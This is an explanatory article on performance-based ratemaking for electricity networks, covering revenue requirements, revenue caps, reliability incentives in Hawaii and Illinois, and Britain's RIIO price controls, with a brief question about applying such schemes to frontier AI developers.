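# Performance-based ratemaking with safety and reliability targets, and whether it could work for AI developers

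## How regulated utilities are paid

Performance-based ratemaking (PBR) is a way of regulating monopoly companies, mainly electricity and gas networks, in which a company's revenue depends partly on how it performs against targets set in advance. The targets may cover costs, the length of power cuts, worker injuries or how long customers wait on the phone. PBR grew out of cost-of-service regulation, the traditional American method, under which a company may collect what the service costs plus a permitted return on its investment. Regulators have mostly added targets, rewards and penalties to the older method rather than replacing it.

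### Why a regulator sets the revenue

Two electricity networks competing in the same streets would each need their own poles, wires and substations, and customers would pay for both sets. *Designing Incentive Regulation in the Electricity Sector* (Brown and Sappington, 2023) cites an average of about $727 a year per customer for the transmission, distribution and administration costs of investor-owned American utilities between 1994 and 2014. Licensing one network is cheaper, but a single seller of an essential service could charge far more than its costs, so a regulator limits what the company may collect and sets minimum standards of service. State public utility commissions do this for local networks in the United States, and the national regulator, Ofgem, does it in Great Britain.

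Brown and Sappington explain why auctioning the right to run the network seldom does the same job as regulation, though it may seem to need less paperwork. Few bidders know a local network well enough to compete hard for it. Nobody can list every aspect of good service in a contract, and an operator that may lose the network at the next auction has little reason to invest in it.

### The cost-of-service formula

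A commission decides how much revenue a company needs in a formal proceeding called a rate case. The calculation is short:

revenue = operating cost + depreciation + tax + (permitted return × rate base)

The rate base is the value of the investment on which the company may earn a return. It is roughly what the company paid for its plant, minus the depreciation it has already charged to customers. Jamison's *Rate of Return* defines the permitted return as the cost of financing that investment, so the return covers lenders' interest as well as shareholders' profit.

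The Institute of Public Utilities' *Handout on Revenue Requirements and RB/ROR* (2017), from Michigan State University, gives a small example. A company has plant that cost 460 (in, say, millions of dollars). Subtracting 148 for accumulated depreciation and 12 for other adjustments leaves a rate base of 300. Half the money came from shareholders, who expect 10 percent, and half from lenders, who charge 8 percent, so the overall return is 9 percent, or 27 a year. Operating costs are 37, depreciation 8 and taxes 14. The company therefore needs 37 + 8 + 14 + 27 = 86, which the regulator divides by expected sales to get a price. The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin does this calculation for a forecast year, usually the first in which the new prices will apply, according to its *Revenue Requirement*.

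The company is not guaranteed to earn the 9 percent. If its costs rise after the rate case, shareholders earn less until the next one. The company may also be barred from charging customers for spending that the regulator considers imprudent.

The method's weakness is that it encourages companies to favor capital spending over operating spending, because only the rate base earns a return. A company that spends 10 on a new substation can add about 0.9 a year to its permitted return, while a company that spends 10 on cutting branches away from power lines gets 10 back at best. Knowledge Problem's *Regulation and Utility Performance* makes the same contrast between capital investment, which earns utilities a profit, and tree trimming, which is an operating expense. A company that cuts its costs also keeps the savings only until the next rate case, which passes them on to customers.

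Utilities can go years without a rate review. Paul Joskow, an MIT economist who has sat on the boards of the utility companies National Grid and Exelon, found that about a third of American electric utilities had no formal rate review between 1958 and 1972, and another third had one. Between reviews, prices stayed fixed and companies kept whatever they saved. Some regulators, mostly in the South, instead adjust prices every year to match what the company actually spent. Joskow considers these automatic plans worse for efficiency than ordinary cost-of-service regulation. Critics of Alabama Power's plan pointed out in 2013 that the company had not faced a contested rate hearing in 30 years.

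### What changes under a revenue cap

A revenue cap deliberately sets the time between rate cases, which is otherwise accidental. The regulator caps revenue for several years, commonly three to five, and raises the cap each year by a formula that does not depend on the company's own spending. The usual formula is inflation minus an expected gain in productivity. If the cap starts at 86, general prices rise by 3 percent and the regulator expects productivity to improve by 1 percent, next year's cap is 87.7. A price cap works the same way but limits the price per unit instead of total revenue. When the term ends, the regulator reviews actual costs and resets the starting point, so cost-of-service regulation remains part of the scheme. In a 550-page Massachusetts order from 2022 for the Boston-area utility NSTAR, Joskow counts about 450 pages on the traditional calculation and a little over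 100 on the performance plan.

If the company in the example cuts the yearly cost of running its network from 37 to 33, it still collects 86 under the cap and keeps the whole 4. After tax at the handout's 25 percent rate, shareholders receive 3, which raises the return on their 150 investment from 10 to 12 percent. Many regulators find this too generous and add earnings sharing, which splits profits outside a set range between the company and its customers. Hawaii's 2020 plan shares both profits above the permitted return and shortfalls below it, while New York's plans share only the excess.

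Joskow (2014), in *Incentive Regulation in Theory and Practice*, describes the whole range with one formula, R = a + (1 − b)C. Here R is the company's revenue, C its actual cost, a an amount the regulator fixes beforehand, and b the share of any saving that the company keeps. Leaving tax aside, the saving of 4 in the example, which lowers total cost from 86 to 82, divides like this:

| Arrangement | b | a | Revenue | Company keeps | Customers save |
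|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of service, reset at once | 0 | 0 | 82 | 0 | 4 |
| Equal sharing | 0.5 | 43 | 84 | 2 | 2 |
| Revenue cap | 1 | 86 | 86 | 4 | 0 |

The choice of b is hard because the regulator lacks two pieces of information. It does not know how cheaply the company could run, and a company with low costs has an incentive to claim that its costs are high, which economists call adverse selection. It also cannot see how hard the managers are trying to cut costs, which is the problem of moral hazard. A full cap gives managers the strongest reason to try, but the regulator must set it high enough for a company whose costs really are high, so a low-cost company keeps the difference as profit. Full reimbursement avoids that extra profit but gives managers no reason to cut costs. In theory, the best b lies in between, and the regulator can do better still by offering a menu of a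 tough cap for companies that know they can beat it and terms closer to reimbursement for the rest. Each company's choice then reveals whether its costs are low or high.

Savings are also worth more to a company the earlier they begin. An annual saving of 4 is worth 20 before the reset if it begins at the start of a five-year cap, but only 8 if it begins in year four. British regulators noticed that companies made their greatest efforts early in each period and eased off as the review approached. Alberta's commission has tried to reduce this effect by letting companies carry part of any above-target return, up to half a percentage point, into the two years after a plan ends.

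### Why service and safety may slip

Under a cost cap, a utility keeps its savings whether they come from better management or from skipped work. *Performance-Based Regulation Options* (Littell and Shipley 2017), a paper for Michigan's regulator, gives the example of tree trimming, which a utility under a cap may skip to increase its earnings, so that ice and wind bring down more lines. Cost-of-service regulation doesn't encourage trimming either, because the company earns no profit on it. Since the damage comes later than the savings, a company that skips trimming can look efficient for some years.

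The statistical evidence fits this account, with some gaps. Brown and Sappington report a study by Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka which found that American utilities under incentive regulation had longer interruptions between 1993 and 1999, except where the plan included explicit penalties for poor service. But states chose their own plans, and a commission that writes penalties may also watch its utilities more closely in other ways, so the penalties may not fully explain the difference. In Britain, one study found that service quality rose under price caps between 1985 and 1998, but the government also privatized the companies in those years, and nobody has cleanly separated the two effects. A later British study found that plans with financial incentives for quality were associated with better quality. This evidence suggests that a price cap need not harm service, but that setting one without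 a quality target is risky.

### What to pay for

Having decided to target service or safety, a regulator must choose what to count. Input measures count resources, such as the money spent on trimming. A process measure records whether the company carried out required steps, such as inspections or reports. Results themselves, in minutes without power or in workers hurt, are the business of output measures. (Some writers keep the word "outcome" for the wider public good, such as clean air, to which a utility's output contributes.)

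Regulators and their advisers mostly prefer paying for outputs to paying for inputs. *Next-Generation Performance-Based Regulation* (Littell, Kadoch and colleagues, 2018) calls paying for inputs "generally a poor practice" because spending is a poor guide to whether anything improved. A panel at the American regulators' annual meeting, covered in Daily Energy Insider's *Regulators weigh how to best utilize utility performance metrics*, also wanted data on outcomes rather than actions. Paying for outputs is attractive because the company knows its own network better than the regulator does. If the regulator pays for fewer minutes of interruption, at a price close to what each avoided minute is worth to customers, the company can work out whether tree trimming, buried cable or more repair crews would reduce interruptions most cheaply.

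The attraction disappears when the regulator cannot observe the result properly, and a performance incentive tied to an output has at least five requirements.

Littell and Shipley advise regulators to use measures that need no subjective analysis to interpret. Electricity has two good ones, usually calculated over a year. SAIDI is the average number of minutes of interruption per customer served, and SAIFI is the average number of interruptions per customer served. Even a clear measure can go wrong if it is narrow. Puget Sound Power and Light, in Washington State, earned high rewards in an energy-saving program by doing very well on efficient showerheads while ignoring other ways to save energy. The state's regulators saw this as manipulation and canceled the program.

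Performance-based ratemaking needs reliable data, but the company usually collects the data that determine its own reward. Joskow (2014) therefore insists on fixed definitions, regular reports and audits, and points out that American commissions spent much of the early twentieth century developing such a system for costs. Accident reports are harder to rely on than accounts because employees can keep quiet about an accident. Littell and Shipley note that British regulators attached no financial incentives to some outputs, partly to avoid tempting companies to misreport incidents.

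The regulator needs a baseline for what the company would have achieved anyway, or customers pay extra for business as usual. It can use the company's own past results or those of similar companies. But results vary from year to year by chance, and a utility serving a city with buried cables is hard to compare with one serving a county with overhead lines.

A target should measure results the company can control, so that it doesn't gain from a mild winter or lose from a hurricane. Averaging over several years helps, and British regulators have used a four-year moving average for unplanned outages. Averaging helps much less with events that happen once in several decades, because most four-year periods won't include one.

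Penalties are limited by what a company can bear. Brown and Sappington stress that a regulator cannot for long hold a network company's profit below the level that attracts new capital, because investment would dry up and customers would suffer. Bankruptcy sets a harder limit. Pacific Gas and Electric filed for it in January 2019, facing billions of dollars in wildfire liabilities. Brown and Sappington also observe that for rare, extreme events, regulators often give up on penalties and instead order particular investments and reimburse the cost, which means paying for inputs again.

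Some important organizations have almost no means to pay a fine. ISO New England, which operates New England's transmission system, is a non-profit with about $100 million of assets, all financed by debt. The transmission owners whose lines it runs have invested about $20 billion. Joskow points out that the operator would pass any fine on to the owners. He suggests rewarding and penalizing the managers through a bonus pool instead.

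### Little theory in the practice

Economists have worked out much of this in detail. For a 2024 review, Joskow went through perhaps 100 commission orders, consultants' reports and similar documents to see how much of that work American regulators had used. He concluded, with regret, that the theory had left "very few clearly visible footprints". The documents rarely if ever mention adverse selection, moral hazard or menus of contracts, and they cite few of the main academic works. Menus are rare even in countries with long experience of incentive regulation. When Joskow wrote his 2014 chapter, he knew of only two cases, both British.

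By a generous count, 39 states had some form of performance-based regulation by 2020, though Joskow could identify only about a dozen that had or were planning a comprehensive plan. Part of the reason is limited staff. Hawaii's commission, which adopted one of the most comprehensive American plans, has 68 permanent employees, and commissions like it learn from one another, from Britain's RIIO price controls, and from non-profit advisers and consultants. Politics also plays a part. A few regulators told Joskow that "incentive regulation" sounds like a gift to the companies, while "performance-based regulation" sounds like pressure on them.

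He also grants that several of these plans contain features the theory recommends, such as profit sharing and periodic resets, though these may not have come from the theory. But regulators assembled most plans from borrowed parts, and a proof that an ideal contract works is weak support for a plan that only resembles it. What happened to the companies' customers and workers is better evidence. The questions are how far such plans have secured reliability and safety, and whether a government could put frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, under one. Some people have already proposed regulating AI as a utility, but an AI developer has no rate base or rate case to which a regulator could attach a safety target, and it is not at all clear that the five requirements could be met.

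## How a reliability index becomes a reward or a penalty

Reliability comes closer to meeting those five requirements than most results a regulator could pay for. Utilities routinely log power cuts, and engineers have standard ways of adding them up. In *State Performance-Based Regulation Using Multiyear Rate Plans for U.S. Electric Utilities*, a study for the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Lowry, Makos and colleagues (2017) found that regulators who cap revenue for several years use performance incentives mostly to protect reliability and customer service.

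Written out as formulas, SAIDI and SAIFI both divide by everyone the company serves, including customers whose lights stayed on:

SAIDI = total customer-minutes of interruption ÷ customers served

SAIFI = total customer interruptions ÷ customers served

Suppose a company with one million customers has two outages in a year. One cuts off 50,000 customers for 120 minutes, and the other cuts off 200,000 for 30 minutes. Each adds 6 million customer-minutes, so SAIDI is 12 million ÷ 1 million, or 12 minutes. Together they cause 250,000 customer interruptions, so SAIFI is 0.25. Dividing 12 by 0.25 gives the average length of an interruption, 48 minutes.

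The two outages count equally in SAIDI, but the short, widespread one counts four times as much in SAIFI. A company paid on SAIFI alone could earn a reward by preventing faults even if it made repairs slowly, which is a reason to use both indices, as Hawaii does.

### From minutes to money

Suppose the regulator sets a SAIDI benchmark of 15 minutes, with a dead band of 1 minute on either side. Outside the dead band each minute is worth $1 million, up to a cap of $5 million in either direction. The company's 12 minutes are 2 minutes better than the edge of the dead band at 14, so it earns $2 million. Other results would bring other payments:

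| SAIDI for the year | Minutes outside the dead band | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 better | +$5 million (cap) |
| 12 | 2 better | +$2 million |
| 15.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 2 worse | −$2 million |
| 30 | 14 worse | −$5 million (cap) |

In Hawaii, the commission raises or lowers the revenue the company may collect by the net amount, and customers' rates change to match. A $2 million reward would cost each of the million customers $2.

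The dead band exists because outages vary from year to year by chance. *Utility Performance Incentive Mechanisms* (Whited, Woolf and Napoleon, 2015), a handbook for regulators, recommends dead bands for this reason. But a company at 15.9 minutes earns nothing by improving to 14.1. The cap protects the company from ruin and its customers from a very large bill, but it also removes the incentive to improve beyond that point, since a company at 30 minutes pays the same penalty as one at 60.

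### Taking storms out of the score

If a storm also cuts off 400,000 customers for 50 hours (3,000 minutes), it adds 1.2 billion customer-minutes, which raises SAIDI from 12 to 1,212 and SAIFI from 0.25 to 0.65. The company would owe about $1.2 billion without a cap, but with the cap it owes $5 million, and nothing else it did that year affects the payment.

Regulators therefore usually leave major events out. SAIDI goes back to 12, and the company collects its $2 million reward from customers, 40 percent of whom have just gone two days without power. The argument for this is that a utility isn't responsible for the weather, and that a score determined almost entirely by one storm doesn't measure the company's ordinary work. In 2015 the average SAIDI of American investor-owned utilities that followed the standard definitions was 237 minutes with major events and 136 without, according to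 figures from Berkeley Lab (2018). Excluding major events lowered SAIFI only from 1.4 to 1.2, because they are few but long.

The rule for deciding what is "major" comes from the engineers' professional association, IEEE (2003), in its Standard 1366. It has four steps:

1. Collect the SAIDI of each day over the last five years, leaving out days without interruptions.
2. Take the natural logarithm of each daily value.
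3. Calculate the average of the logarithms, α, and their standard deviation, β.
4. Set the threshold at e^(α + 2.5β). Any day with a higher SAIDI is a major event day.

The method needs logarithms because daily SAIDI is very lopsided, with many tiny values and a few very large ones. Taking logs brings the values closer to a bell curve, on which about 0.6 percent of days, or two or three a year, lie more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average. An outage that lasts several days counts entirely on the day it began, as the Canadian Electricity Association (2015) explains, so all 50 hours of the storm go into one day's total and are excluded together.

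Say the company in the example has only a handful of outage days a year, with α = 0.7 and β = 0.8. The threshold is then e^2.7, or 14.9 minutes. The storm day, at 1,200 minutes, is excluded from the index as a major event, and the two ordinary outages, at 6 minutes each, are included. A real network of a million customers has small faults somewhere almost every day, which lowers the threshold. With α = −3.9 and β = 1.2, it would be about 0.4 minutes, and both ordinary outages would also be excluded as major events. The calculation doesn't include cause, so they would be excluded even if the company's own crews had caused them.

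The threshold also means that a slightly longer outage can turn a penalty into a reward. Suppose that, instead of the storm, the company with the 14.9-minute threshold has one more bad day, which adds 14 minutes. SAIDI for the year is 26 and the company pays the full $5 million. If repairs drag on until that day's total reaches 15 minutes, the day becomes a major event, SAIDI returns to 12 and the company collects $2 million, so the extra minute is worth $7 million to it. Deliberately slowing repairs would be risky, since crews and auditors might reveal it, but a regulator should still check days that barely exceed the threshold.

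Billinton and Acharya (2006), in *Major event day segmentation*, objected that a utility's daily results don't necessarily follow the log-normal pattern that the rule for identifying major event days assumes. *Evaluating the Performance of the IEEE Standard 1366 Method* compared the rule with several alternatives on a large sample of utilities, measuring how steady SAIDI was from year to year with major events excluded. Each alternative made SAIDI steadier for some utilities and less steady for others, sometimes dramatically so.

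### Hawaii's tariff

Hawaii's scheme is close to the textbook design. Its terms are in Hawaiian Electric's *Performance Incentive Mechanism Provision* (2021), whose reliability pages the state commission last revised in April 2026. The SAIDI benchmark is 57.66 minutes, which comes from the company's record for 2010 to 2019. The dead band is one standard deviation of that record, or 5.26 minutes, on either side. Beyond it the penalty rises in a straight line and reaches its maximum of $1,463,066 at two standard deviations:

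penalty = maximum × (result − benchmark − dead band) ÷ dead band

A year of 65 minutes would cost the company 1,463,066 × 2.08 ÷ 5.26, or about $579,000. The company gets no reward for a good year. SAIFI has a penalty of the same size, with a benchmark of 0.646 interruptions. The current terms apply to 2024, 2025 and 2026, and two of those years had ended before the commission's latest revision.

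These indices cover only part of the network. Since the 2023 wildfire that destroyed much of Lahaina on Maui, which a sister company serves, fire safety has conflicted with reliability. Settings that switch a line off faster after a fault, or keep it off, make sparks less likely but outages longer. The tariff therefore leaves out circuits with such settings, along with deliberate shutoffs in dangerous weather. This avoids penalizing the company for preventing fires, but customers on those circuits lose whatever protection the penalty gave them.

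The statistical method works less well for outages that start at power plants, which have their own indices. Because these outages are rare and vary a great deal, the dead band is 2.90 minutes a year, larger than the benchmark of 2.17 minutes. The company can therefore have up to 5.07 minutes of plant-caused interruption a year, more than twice the normal amount, without paying a penalty. This problem gets worse as events become rarer.

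### The Illinois measures

Commonwealth Edison (ComEd) delivers power to about 4 million customers in and around Chicago. A 2021 state law required performance measures for it, and the Illinois Commerce Commission approved the first set in 2022. Rewards and penalties are set in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point of return on equity, the shareholders' part of the rate base. Hill (2025), a consultant testifying for a consumer group and an environmental group, estimated in *Direct Testimony of David Hill* that ComEd's rate base would be at least $17.3 billion at the end of 2027, half of it equity. One basis point would then be worth about $865,000 a year.

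Under the first set, ComEd's return can rise or fall by up to 5 basis points depending on its SAIDI. ComEd proposed excluding up to nine major event days a year. *PBR State Working Group Examination of Examples PIMs*, a set of case studies by NARUC, the national association of state regulators, records that commissioners from other states wondered whether these would be the first nine or nine chosen some other way.

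ComEd's *Multi-Year Performance and Tracking Metrics Plan*, its proposal for 2028 to 2031, replaces the nine days with a definition. A day counts as an extreme weather event if at least 10,000 customers, about 0.25% of the total, lose power for three hours or more. Unlike the IEEE rule, the definition requires weather to be the cause, so a failure during the company's own maintenance stays in the score. But the threshold is low. In the plan's illustrative figures for 2023, ComEd's customers have 31.82 minutes of counted interruption and another 303.46 minutes on seven excluded days.

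A separate measure, worth up to 1 basis point, covers the storms. ComEd sorts them into four sizes and calculates, for each size, the usual share of customers who wait more than 12 hours for power. A storm is a success if its share is below the usual one, and the score is the percentage of storms that are successes. The measure gives ComEd a reason to restore power quickly, but it ignores how far a storm's share exceeds the usual one. If the usual share for the largest storms is 25 percent, a storm that leaves 26 percent of customers waiting that long counts the same as one that leaves 90 percent waiting.

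Because SAIDI is an average, it can also improve while a few streets repeatedly lose power. In communities that the state classes as disadvantaged, where about 42 percent of ComEd's customers live, the utility would also count people who have three or more interruptions a year for three consecutive years, or an outage of at least eight hours in each of three years. In the illustrative figures, the first group has 1,286 people and the second has 228, too few to noticeably change an average over 1.4 million.

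| | Hawaiian Electric, 2024–2026 | ComEd, proposed for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the dead band | 57.66 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Half-width of the dead band | 5.26 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Full penalty from | 68.18 minutes | 29.9 minutes |
| Largest penalty | $1.46 million | about $3.5 million |
| Largest reward | none | about $3.5 million |
| Cost of one minute beyond the dead band | about $278,000 | about $3.1 million |

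ComEd's figures in the table, which are illustrative and use Hill's estimate of the rate base, show how much a dead band matters. ComEd's counted SAIDI in the plan's five sample years runs from 25.6 to 32.8 minutes. On the 2028 scale, two of those years would bring the full penalty, two the full reward, and one a result in between. Hawaii's method would give ComEd a dead band of about 3.4 minutes on either side instead of half a minute. Some of the variation may be real improvement, since the last three sample years are better than the first two, but a scheme this narrow would often reward or penalize ComEd for luck.

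The choice of baseline matters as much. In the first Illinois case, ComEd proposed using two years of data, and its opponents wanted more because a company can pick a period that makes its early targets easy. The new proposal takes the five years from 2023 to 2027, drops the best and the worst, and averages the rest. Targets then tighten until SAIDI is 9 percent lower in 2033. Those five years include all four years of the first scheme, so improvements under the first scheme make the next scheme's targets harder. If ComEd cut SAIDI by one minute in 2026 only, and 2026 ended up among the three middle years, every target from 2028 would be a third of a minute tougher. Over four years, that could cost the company more than the cut had earned it in 2026. A lasting improvement would still earn the company money, but for a limited time.

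The numbers come from ComEd's own interruption reporting system. Illinois Commerce Commission staff asked the commission to reaffirm its rules on the independence of the measures' outside evaluator. ComEd files each year's result with its annual cost reconciliation, as it did for 2025 (ComEd, *Public Notice*, 2026), and one combined adjustment goes into customers' delivery rates.

### How much money, and in which direction

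In principle, the rate per minute should equal what customers would pay to avoid a minute of interruption, and the company would then improve reliability as long as doing so cost less than that. ComEd's proposed slope of $3.1 million a minute, spread over 4.1 million customers, is roughly 75 cents per customer per minute. Hill complains that ComEd didn't supply this kind of figure. Its filing gave basis points and percentage improvements, but neither the rate base nor the dollars per unit of improvement, so nobody could compare the price with the benefit.

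The record of the first Illinois case suggests that regulators set the size of the reward or penalty more roughly. The commission's staff wanted 36 basis points for all the measures together, because 36 divides easily by the six measures they proposed. ComEd wanted 60, the most the law allows. The Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group, wanted 42, and the NARUC case study could not determine why. The commission acknowledged gaps in the data on costs and benefits. In its later ruling on the 2028 to 2031 measures, it agreed that the utilities had not adequately shown net benefits and told them to develop a better method for future rounds, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *Illinois Regulators Center Affordability for Customers in Landmark Utility Decisions*, a press release from a party to the case.

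Hawaii's commission caps the penalty for each of the two main indices at 0.20 percent of the company's equity, or 20 basis points, scaled down to the share of customers on the circuits that count. Two decades earlier, *Performance-Based Regulation in a Restructured Electric Industry* (Biewald, Woolf and colleagues, 1997), a report for NARUC, recommended service-quality penalties of at least 100 basis points, to get and hold managers' attention. For South Australia's distributor, the scheme in the Australian Energy Regulator's (AER) *Final decision SA Power Networks distribution determination 2020-25* (2020) puts 5 percent of revenue at stake, as a reward or a penalty. For the small company in the previous section, with revenue of 86 and equity of 150, that would be 4.3 before tax and 3.2 after it, or about 215 basis points.

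ComEd's 4 or 5 basis points look small beside these figures and beside the rest of its business. At the previous section's 10 percent return on equity, the company could earn another $3.5 million a year by adding $70 million, or 0.4 percent, to its rate base, although part of that return only compensates shareholders for the use of their money. Ordinary cost reviews also involve larger sums. In December 2025 the commission cut $25.4 million from ComEd's request to reconcile its 2024 spending, according to the Illinois Commerce Commission's *ICC issues decision on ComEd rate reconciliation* (2025). That is nearly six times the most ComEd could earn from 5 basis points, by Hill's estimate.

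Small payments may still be sensible when the measure is noisy or the regulator is unsure of the benchmark. Whited and colleagues warn that a reward can easily exceed the benefit to customers, and that managers may neglect work that earns no reward. Large payments based on a doubtful measure make both problems worse.

Regulators also have to choose whether to pay rewards. Hawaii charges for poor reliability and pays nothing for good reliability, but for call centers it pays or charges up to $911,364 depending on how many calls staff answer within 30 seconds. Illinois uses equal rewards and penalties for SAIDI, though the parties to the first case disagreed about whether the law required them to be equal for every measure or only for the whole set.

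The main objection to rewards is that customers already pay for reliable service in their ordinary rates, and the state regulators who studied the Illinois case listed extra payment for basic service among its drawbacks. A penalty-only scheme has two drawbacks. A company already inside the dead band gains nothing by improving, and chance can only hurt the company. If Hawaiian Electric's results follow a bell curve around the benchmark, with the standard deviation the tariff assumes, the company will pay a penalty in about one year in six even if its service has not got worse. These penalties would average roughly $110,000 a year, a small charge for bad luck. With equal rewards and penalties, good and bad luck would cancel out over time, but customers would carry some of the risk. Woolf (2023), in *Performance Indices*, a training course for South Carolina's regulators, describes the same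 trade-off, in which rewards put customers at risk and penalties put the company at risk.

### What happened to outages

Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka found that incentive regulation in the United States was associated with longer interruptions only where plans lacked explicit penalties. They did not establish how large a penalty has to be, so their study is weak support for a scheme worth 4 basis points.

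Ontario's experience points the same way, though less clearly. The province put dozens of power distributors on multiyear plans starting in the late 1990s. *Ontario's Failed Experiment (Part 1)* (2009), an article in the trade magazine Public Utilities Fortnightly, reported that reliability had declined after ten years of incentive regulation. Worse weather or aging equipment could also have caused the decline, and it is hard to tell without similar distributors outside the scheme to compare them with.

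Lowry and colleagues studied six cases, among them Ontario, California, New York and Great Britain, whose price controls include payments for interruptions. For the North American cases, they compared the companies' productivity growth with the American norm. Productivity grew significantly faster at utilities that went many years without a rate case, and the researchers conclude that savings of 3 to 10 percent of cost after ten years appear achievable. But companies tend to stay out of rate cases when conditions already favor them, so those conditions may explain some of the difference. The study's summary gives a figure for cost but none for reliability, which customers would notice sooner.

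The largest reported effect comes from Latin America and the Caribbean. Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services*, followed 143 distributors from 2003 to 2019 and estimated that after regulators introduced financial incentives for quality, SAIDI fell by 40 percent on average and SAIFI by 45 percent. The sample is large and covers several years before and after many of the reforms. But governments often reform quality rules at the same time as they raise investment or reorganize the companies, so the estimate may include some of the effect of those changes. The result may also not carry over to networks that are already reliable. A 40 percent cut at ComEd would remove about 11 of its 28 counted minutes, whereas the company's proposal for 2033 would remove two and a half.

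## Britain's RIIO price controls

While a penalty on SAIDI covers one result of a utility's work, Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, sets a network company's whole revenue for several years at once, including payments for reliability. Ofgem calls this framework RIIO, short for "Revenue = Incentives + Innovation + Outputs". The equation expresses an aim rather than a way to calculate revenue. Ofgem wants companies to earn their money by delivering results, and to earn more by delivering them well, under a revenue cap that leaves some room for new methods.

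RIIO-1 began on 1 April 2013 and lasted eight years for the gas networks and the high-voltage electricity network. RIIO-2 followed until 31 March 2026, and RIIO-3 runs from then until 31 March 2031. Local electricity networks have a separate timetable. Their current price control lasts until 31 March 2028, according to Ofgem's *RIIO-ED2 Draft Determinations* (2022).

### One company's revenue

In December 2024, SP Transmission, which owns the high-voltage network in southern Scotland, sent Ofgem a business plan for RIIO-3, as did every other gas and transmission company. According to Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025), each company had to set up an independent group of stakeholders to challenge its plan and support large projects with engineering papers. Ofgem then estimated what a company of average efficiency would need to spend, and took off 1 percent a year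 for future productivity gains. It published a draft decision in July 2025 and the final decision that December.

SP Transmission asked for £2,224.2 million of core spending over the five years, in 2023/24 prices. In the SP Transmission annex to its *RIIO-3 Final Determinations* (2025), Ofgem allowed £1,996.6 million, 10.2 percent less.

A company gains by overstating its costs. Ofgem tries to offset this with the Business Plan Incentive, which rewards companies whose plans offer value for money and useful information and penalizes companies whose plans are poor. SP Transmission earned 6.5 basis points of return on equity for the costs part of its plan, while the other two transmission companies earned 1.4 and 0.4.

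The allowance covers capital and operating spending together. SP Transmission collects 46 percent of it from customers in the year of the spending and adds the other 54 percent to its rate base, which Ofgem calls the regulatory asset value. Its yearly revenue is then roughly:

revenue = 46% of spending + depreciation + tax + (permitted return × rate base) + incentive payments

If the company spends its allowance evenly, at about £400 million a year, customers pay £184 million straight away and £216 million goes into the rate base. They repay that £216 million over 45 years, at £4.8 million a year, and pay a 5.63 percent return on the remaining balance. That return is about £12 million in the first year. They also keep paying for what the company built earlier.

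Ofgem sets in advance the share of a company's spending that goes into the rate base. The share is 54 percent whatever the company buys, so a substation and a tree-trimming crew that cost the same add the same amount to the rate base. The company therefore has much less reason to favor capital spending than an American utility under cost-of-service regulation. The share rises to 85 percent for spending that Ofgem approves later, during the control.

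Innovation funding is small. SP Transmission has £22.5 million for early research and development, about 1 percent of its core allowance, and can compete for a share of a £500 million fund. Ofgem funds research separately because it often pays back only after a price control has ended, when the savings go to customers.

### When spending differs from the allowance

SP Transmission shares any underspend or overspend against its allowance with customers. Under RIIO-2, transmission companies' share was 33 to 49 percent. In the electricity transmission annex to the *RIIO-3 Final Determinations* (2025), Ofgem cut this to 25 percent of the first 5 percent of any difference from the allowance, 10 percent of the next 15 percent, and 5 percent of anything beyond that. This means that b, in the formula from the first section, falls as costs move away from the allowance.

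Applied to SP Transmission's core allowance, before tax, the sharing works like this:

| Spending over five years | Difference from allowance | Company gains or pays | Customers gain or pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% under | £100m | gains £25m | gain £75m |
| 10% under | £200m | gains £35m | gain £165m |
| 30% over | £599m | pays £65m | pay £534m |

At the lowest RIIO-2 share, the 30 percent overrun would have cost the company £198 million.

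Ofgem made the change because RIIO-3 involves far more construction than earlier controls, and large overruns could deter investors or raise the return they ask for. Its draft would have made customers pay all of any overrun beyond 15 percent. A consumer group objected that customers would then bear the cost of bad planning and careless purchasing, and Ofgem instead required companies to pay 5 percent of it. The objection still partly applies, since a company that has already overspent by 20 percent pays only 5p of each further pound.

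National Grid Electricity Transmission, which owns the transmission network in England and Wales, wanted a larger share of overspending and savings on costs it can control and a smaller share on costs it cannot. This is sensible in theory, but Ofgem refused because companies could move costs between the categories, booking overspending where they pay little of it and savings where they keep more.

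### Obligations, deliverables and incentives

A cap on total spending gives a company a reason to skip work. SP Transmission keeps 25 percent of any savings, so it could gain £5 million by skipping a £20 million job. Ofgem has several ways to prevent this, which differ in what happens when a company fails to deliver.

Licence obligations are minimum standards, such as the duty on transmission companies to help the national system operator with its long-term network plan. A company may face enforcement action for breaching one but earns no reward for exceeding it.

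With a price control deliverable, Ofgem funds a particular piece of work and takes the money back if the company doesn't do it. For routine work, the amount to return is calculated automatically. SP Transmission has funding for 186 electric vehicles and returns a set amount for each one it doesn't buy or lease. For larger projects, Ofgem examines what the company delivered before deciding what to take back. National Grid has £114.6 million on these terms to reduce leaks of SF6, a powerful greenhouse gas that insulates high-voltage equipment.

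Output delivery incentives are Ofgem's version of the performance incentives in Hawaii and Illinois, though some have no financial reward or penalty. For example, companies publish annual reports on their environmental commitments, and a poor record damages only their reputation. Ofgem says it is more likely to rely on reputation where it is unsure that it can set a sound target, measure performance and put a value on the result for customers.

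Electricity transmission has six financial incentives in RIIO-3. By far the largest is for finishing major new lines on time, which could add up to 3.75 percentage points a year to a company's return on equity or subtract up to 1.87. The incentive for connecting customers promptly can add up to 0.40 points or subtract up to 0.20, and the one for gas leaks from equipment can add or subtract up to 0.28. Two more, for reducing the cost of running the system and for innovative delivery, carry rewards but no penalties. The incentive for avoiding power cuts can add about 0.01 points. The sizes of the payments reflect the government's aim of connecting new wind farms and other low-carbon generation quickly.

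### Changes during the five years

SP Transmission's £2 billion is only a starting point. Ofgem has initially approved £10.7 billion for the three electricity transmission companies, but investment over the period could exceed £70 billion, depending on which lines the country turns out to need. A fixed allowance for all of it would be little better than a guess, and an error would give someone a windfall.

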